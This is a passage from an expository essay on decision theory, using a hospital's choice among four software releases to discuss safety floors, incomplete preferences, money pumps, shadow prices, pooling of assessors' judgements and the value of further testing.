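101 × safety + accuracy

reproduces the priority order exactly. One safety point adds 101, and accuracy can never add more than 100. With scores to three decimal places, a multiplier of 100,001 works. Debreu's result rules out a score for every conceivable ranking, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to deny having one.

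However, the proof doesn't guarantee a weighted sum. No sum of values could reproduce the ranking of nine pairs of grades, but the pairs can still be scored from 9 for the best down to 1 for the worst.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

The weak point is the claim that consistent decisions form a complete ranking. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives the usual defence, that "people, in the end, make choices", but also lists reasons why a comparison may stay unresolved, such as unclear properties or too little time. A hospital that installs S shows only that it was willing to do so. It might have thought S better, thought the two options equal, or had no view but needed to meet a deadline.

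A small change to one option can show whether two options are tied or simply unranked. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, uses the example of a diner who finds neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the diner still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. The original desserts therefore weren't equally tasty, because any improvement would have broken a tie. Similarly, suppose the reviewers prefer neither Q nor S, and Q's maker then cuts its price enough to raise its affordability by one point. They prefer the cheaper Q to the old one but still don't prefer it to S. Giving each option a single score can't represent these preferences, because S would need the same score as both versions of Q, and the cheaper version must score higher than the old one. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same argument with three pizza toppings.

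People do seem to have such attitudes. Chang cites experimental support, and *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) draws on psychology to argue that people's stated preferences shift systematically with how the options are presented. If the shifts were only random, an analyst could treat them as noise around a complete ranking.

Philosophers disagree about what to do in these cases. Isaac Levi, whose *Hard Choices* (1986) shares its title with Chang's paper, holds that people often have to choose before they have resolved a conflict between their values. A rational choice then only has to be admissible, not the best. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* gives his test for admissibility, which an option passes if it has the highest expected value under at least one of the probability and value functions the person is prepared to use.

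Levi's rule can produce choices that no ranking explains. Suppose the hospital has no floor and has stated nothing about its weights. If only Q and S are available, both are admissible, because each wins under some weights. Adding P makes Q inadmissible, because no weights put Q ahead of both P and S. A ranking that allowed either Q or S in the first choice would have to treat them as tied, so adding P could not eliminate Q and leave S. Levi therefore stresses in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* that comparing options two at a time can't always settle what to choose. His rule also gives the hospital a reason to apply its floor first, since otherwise a release that falls below the floor can eliminate one that meets it.

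Chang holds that the pie and the sorbet are "on a par" rather than incomparable. She treats this as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, and uses it to explain hard choices. Two things on a par are in the same neighbourhood of value but differ too much in kind to be equal. On this view, someone facing such a choice can create a reason for one option by committing to it, as when a person chooses philosophy over law by committing to a life of intellectual excitement. The hospital could likewise commit to S, the safer release, without claiming that S was better all along.

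If parity exists, the reviewers should also be careful about claiming that one design dominates another. Chang points out that two careers can be on a par in every respect except salary without the better-paid one being better overall. A reviewer who writes "neither is clearer" may therefore mean that two designs are equally clear or that they are clear in very different ways, and only equal clarity supports a claim of dominance.

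The hospital can act on either account. Levi would let it choose S or Q, and Chang would have it commit to one. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) find that small-improvement cases need not make rational choice impossible. They suggest the cases are a problem only for someone who insists that the underlying ranking is complete.

### Money pumps

The best-known argument that preferences ought to be complete is that gaps in them can cost money. A money pump is a series of trades in which someone pays for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew all the offers in advance.

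Suppose the hospital has a contract for S and has no preference between S and Q, even if either costs €100 or €200 more. A dealer offers to swap S for Q, then to swap Q back for S for €100. Neither offer is worse than what the hospital has at the time, so it may accept both and end up with S again, having paid €100. But it may also refuse, so this money pump doesn't force a loss. Gustafsson (2022) concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a cautious agent would avoid it by refusing the first swap.

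He therefore designs a pump that exploits the caution. The dealer makes four offers in turn. Accepting one ends the bargaining, and refusing all four lets the hospital keep S for free:

1. Keep S and pay €100.
2. Keep S and pay €200.
3. Take Q for free.
4. Take Q and pay €100.

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer, where the hospital might pay €100 for Q because it has no preference between that and S. Refusing free Q at the third offer would therefore risk paying €100 for it, with no chance of anything the hospital prefers to free Q, so it would accept. At the second offer, it would be choosing between S for €200 and free Q, and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying €200 for S, again with no chance of anything it prefers to S for €100. So the cautious hospital pays €100 at once, although it could have kept S for nothing.

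*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility, proposes blocking the money pump by never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, a hospital that has refused S for €100 won't then accept S for €200, and one that has refused free Q won't pay €100 for Q. It ends up with S or Q for free. The policy never requires the hospital to act against a preference if its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

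The dispute is about whether past offers may affect a present choice. Gustafsson assumes they may not. At the fourth offer, free Q is no longer available, so having refused it is a sunk cost and only the remaining options count. He defends this assumption at length and accepts that his argument needs it. But the hospital is using its minutes to choose between two options when its preferences allow either, which is different from treating a lost option as still available. That seems sensible for an institution that keeps minutes, so the pump gives the hospital a reason to remember its refusals, not to invent a preference between Q and S.

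Another worry is that such policies indirectly fill in the missing preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule under which an agent compares whole plans and picks one that is acceptable at the time. A commenter on the paper objects that this merely fills all the gaps at the start. For a single purchase, that does little harm. Once the hospital has picked S, it acts as though S ranked higher, but it hasn't claimed that S is better, and next year's panel may pick Q.

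Gaps in preferences cause a clearer problem when outcomes are uncertain. Leaving the floor aside, a lottery that gives the hospital S with a 70% chance and P with a 30% chance has the same average scores as the earlier mixture of S and P, which beats Q on every criterion. A hospital that compares options by their averages under every weighting must therefore prefer the lottery to Q. But if it has stated no weights, it prefers neither S nor P to Q, so it would prefer the lottery while knowing that neither result would be preferable to Q. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough set of options can't satisfy both a standard axiom about mixing gambles and the principle that a better gamble must have some outcome that is better than some outcome of the other. Avoiding this conflict is an advantage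 of complete preferences, and it matters to the hospital whenever it averages over possible safety scores for R.

### A description and a target

Even if the critic is right that the hospital's decisions form a complete ranking, it doesn't follow that the hospital should give vendors a weighted sum to maximise.

A score that describes a ranking is assigned after the decisions have been made. The points 4, 3, 2 and 1 summarise how the hospital ranks four releases, and nobody can use them to judge a fifth. Extending them requires a formula, and different formulas can put the four releases in the same order but rank other releases differently. For example, a weighted sum that puts 0.9 of the weight on safety and splits the rest equally among the other criteria gives S, Q, R and P about 86, 69, 60 and 37, in the same order as the points. But it gives 54 to a release that the hospital rejects,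 with 49 for safety and 100 on everything else, and only 47 to one that the hospital accepts, with 50 for safety and 20 on everything else.

Agreement with past decisions is weak evidence that a score is safe to give to an optimiser, because an optimiser searches mainly among cases those decisions did not test.

The hospital can still use numbers. A gated total is also a score, and P's maker can't raise it from 0 by improving clarity. The important question is which losses can be made up for elsewhere in the score, and the hidden-score argument doesn't settle it.

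### The price of a floor

Even a floor implies a trade-off, because people give up something else to gain the last point it requires. Economists call the amount they give up for that point the floor's shadow price.

Suppose a maker has 100 units of effort, and each further point takes more effort than the one before. A safety score of s takes s²/100 units, and a clarity score of c takes c²/100. The hospital pays for clarity alone but requires a safety score of at least 50. The maker uses 25 units to reach 50, and the other 75 give a clarity score of √7,500, or 86.6. Raising the required safety score to 51 would reduce clarity to 86.0, a loss of about 0.6 points.

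A Lagrange multiplier, λ, gives the price directly. Instead of imposing the floor, the hospital could pay the maker according to

c + λ(s − 50).

The maker puts all its effort into safety (s) and clarity (c), so s² + c² = 10,000, and it does best where s/c = λ. To get s = 50 and c = 86.6, the hospital has to set the price λ at 50/86.6, or 0.577. With a safety floor of 80, clarity would be 60 and the price 1.33. If the hospital already paid equally for safety and clarity, the maker would choose 70.7 of each, so a floor of 50 would have a price of zero.

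So the critic is right that a floor that restricts anyone means giving something up. At the maker's present costs, the hospital's standard means forgoing the extra 0.58 of clarity it could get by accepting 49. The hospital would still refuse that trade, though it would have a reason to reconsider the floor if the loss of clarity became enormous.

A designer who doesn't know the maker's costs can find the price by trial. One method raises λ when safety is too low and lowers it when safety is too high:

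new λ = old λ + 0.01 × (50 − s), but never below 0.

| Round | λ | Safety | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 44.7 | 89.4 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 48.4 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 0.569 | 49.5 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 0.574 | 49.8 | 86.7 |

At any one moment, constrained optimisation looks the same as a weighted sum, but the two differ when the effort needed to reach a score changes. Suppose each safety score comes to take twice as much effort. With λ fixed at 0.577, the maker lets safety fall to 26.7 and raises clarity to 92.6. If λ can adjust, it rises to 1.41, safety returns to 50 and clarity drops to 70.7. Constrained optimisation therefore maintains the safety floor by changing the exchange rate between safety and clarity, which a fixed weight keeps constant. This also eases the problem that a designer using weights to steer effort had to know how much effort each score takes.

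The method has limits. Every round in the table is still below 50, so the hospital has to check the finished release against the floor. If each point takes the same effort as the last, the best response jumps from one extreme to the other as λ changes, and λ may swing back and forth without settling. The method also satisfies only the constraint the designer wrote, so if that is an average of 50 across a vendor's products, the vendor can meet it with one release at 90 and another at 10. If no release can reach the floor, λ keeps rising, which is at least a useful warning.

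### Pooling the assessors' judgements

So far, most of the scores have come from the panel as a whole. When assessors disagree, the hospital's decision can depend on whether it combines their judgements on each criterion or their overall verdicts.

Suppose a release must pass on both safety and accuracy, and three assessors judge it.

| Assessor | Safety | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | accept |
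| 2 | pass | fail | reject |
| 3 | fail | pass | reject |
| Majority | pass | pass | reject |

If the hospital takes a majority on each criterion, the release passes both by two to one, and the hospital accepts it. If it instead takes a majority of the overall verdicts, it rejects the release by two to one, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly.

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss this pattern as the "doctrinal" or "discursive" paradox and prove that the problem is general. Roughly, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it must handle any consistent judgements the assessors might hold, count all assessors equally, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. Majority voting on all three columns fails because the panel would hold that the release passes both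 requirements and also that it should be rejected.

Both ways of pooling avoid the contradiction by putting only some of the questions to a vote. In pooling by criterion, the panel votes on safety and accuracy and deduces the verdict from the results. In pooling by verdict, the panel votes only on the verdict, so it has no agreed reasons for its decision.

Their error rates also differ. Suppose each assessor judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, and all the errors are independent.

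| The release in fact meets | Accepted when pooling by criterion | Accepted when pooling by verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both requirements | 80% | 70% |
| One requirement | 9% | 7% |
| Neither | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Pooling by verdict is stricter because an assessor who makes one mistake about a good release usually rejects it, and that rejection counts as a full vote. Pooling by criterion lets the other two assessors correct the mistake.

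Pooling by criterion therefore suits a panel whose members are trying to establish the same facts, especially if different members know about different things. It also suits a hospital that has to give reasons, because the verdict follows from them. If false acceptance is the main worry, the hospital can require unanimity on safety and keep a simple majority for accuracy. Pooling by verdict fits better when the assessors speak for different groups with their own requirements. If three clinics must share one release and two of them can't use it, the release could still win a majority on every criterion.

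Neither kind of vote should override a specific finding. If one nurse finds a screen that shows micrograms as milligrams and two others miss it, the hospital should check the screen instead of counting votes. The order of steps also matters for numerical scores. If three measurements are 40, 52 and 54 and the minimum is 50, two of them pass, but their average of 48.7 fails. If they measure the same quantity equally well, the hospital should average them before applying the minimum, and take the uncertainty into account.

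### The procedure on the four releases

Before anyone sees the scores, the hospital sets a safety floor of 50, says that a score of exactly 50 passes, and requires 95% confidence that a release meets it. The reviewers also answer questions about imaginary releases and agree that the safety weight should be between 0.35 and 0.45. They declare 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as their central weights. The hospital then works through the releases:

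1. **Vetoes.** P fails with 30, and its accuracy and price don't enter into it. S passes, and so does Q, since a measured 70 is about three standard uncertainties above the floor even if its tests were as imprecise as R's. R has only an 89% chance of meeting the floor, so its verdict is undecided and it goes back for more safety tests.
2. **Dominance.** Neither Q nor S dominates the other, so the hospital needs its declared trade-offs.
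3. **Trade-offs.** Since S leads Q whenever the safety weight is above one third, it wins at every weight the panel accepts, by 0.5 to 3.5 points.
4. **Choice.** S is the best of the releases that the hospital can accept today.

The hospital records each result with its basis:

| Release | Result | Basis | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | rejected | safety of 30 against a floor of 50 | a new version with better safety |
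| Q | acceptable, not chosen | S leads at every declared weight | a safety weight below one third |
| R | undecided | 89% chance of meeting the floor | further safety tests |
| S | chosen | passes the floor and beats Q | a sound result for R, or new evidence about S |

The record should keep the original scores beside these results, with the source and uncertainty of each. It should also include the reason for the floor, the date the panel declared its weights, the pooling method and any dissent. Finally, it should distinguish what the tests established, such as P's score of 30 for safety, from what the panel decided, such as giving safety a weight of at least 0.35.

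R still complicates the purchase, because it may be better than S. At the central weights, R's total is 48 plus 0.4 times its safety score, so it overtakes S's 69 if its safety is above 52.5. There is about an 80% chance of that. (Over the whole declared range, the score R needs runs from the floor of 50 to about 59, so a result of 55 would send the panel back to its weights.)

More evidence is worth paying for only if it might change the decision, and it is worth no more than the improvement it is expected to bring. If a perfect test showed R's safety to be above 52.5, the hospital would switch from S to R and gain 0.4 points for every point above that. Otherwise it would keep S and gain nothing. The average gain over R's possible safety scores is about 2.5 points, equivalent to 25 points of affordability under the declared weights. A real test would be worth less because it would leave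 some doubt.

Waiting for test results also loses points. Suppose the new contract will run for 36 months, and the old software meets the floor but totals 30 points less than S. The perfect test is worth 2.5 × 36 = 90 points over the contract, and each month of waiting loses 30. The hospital should therefore buy S now if the tests would take more than three months, and that limit is shorter once it counts the cost of the tests. It could also install S now, on a contract that lets it switch, while R is tested. The benefit of testing then has to exceed only the cost of the tests and of switching, because patients are no longer waiting for the result. Either way, R stays undecided in the record.
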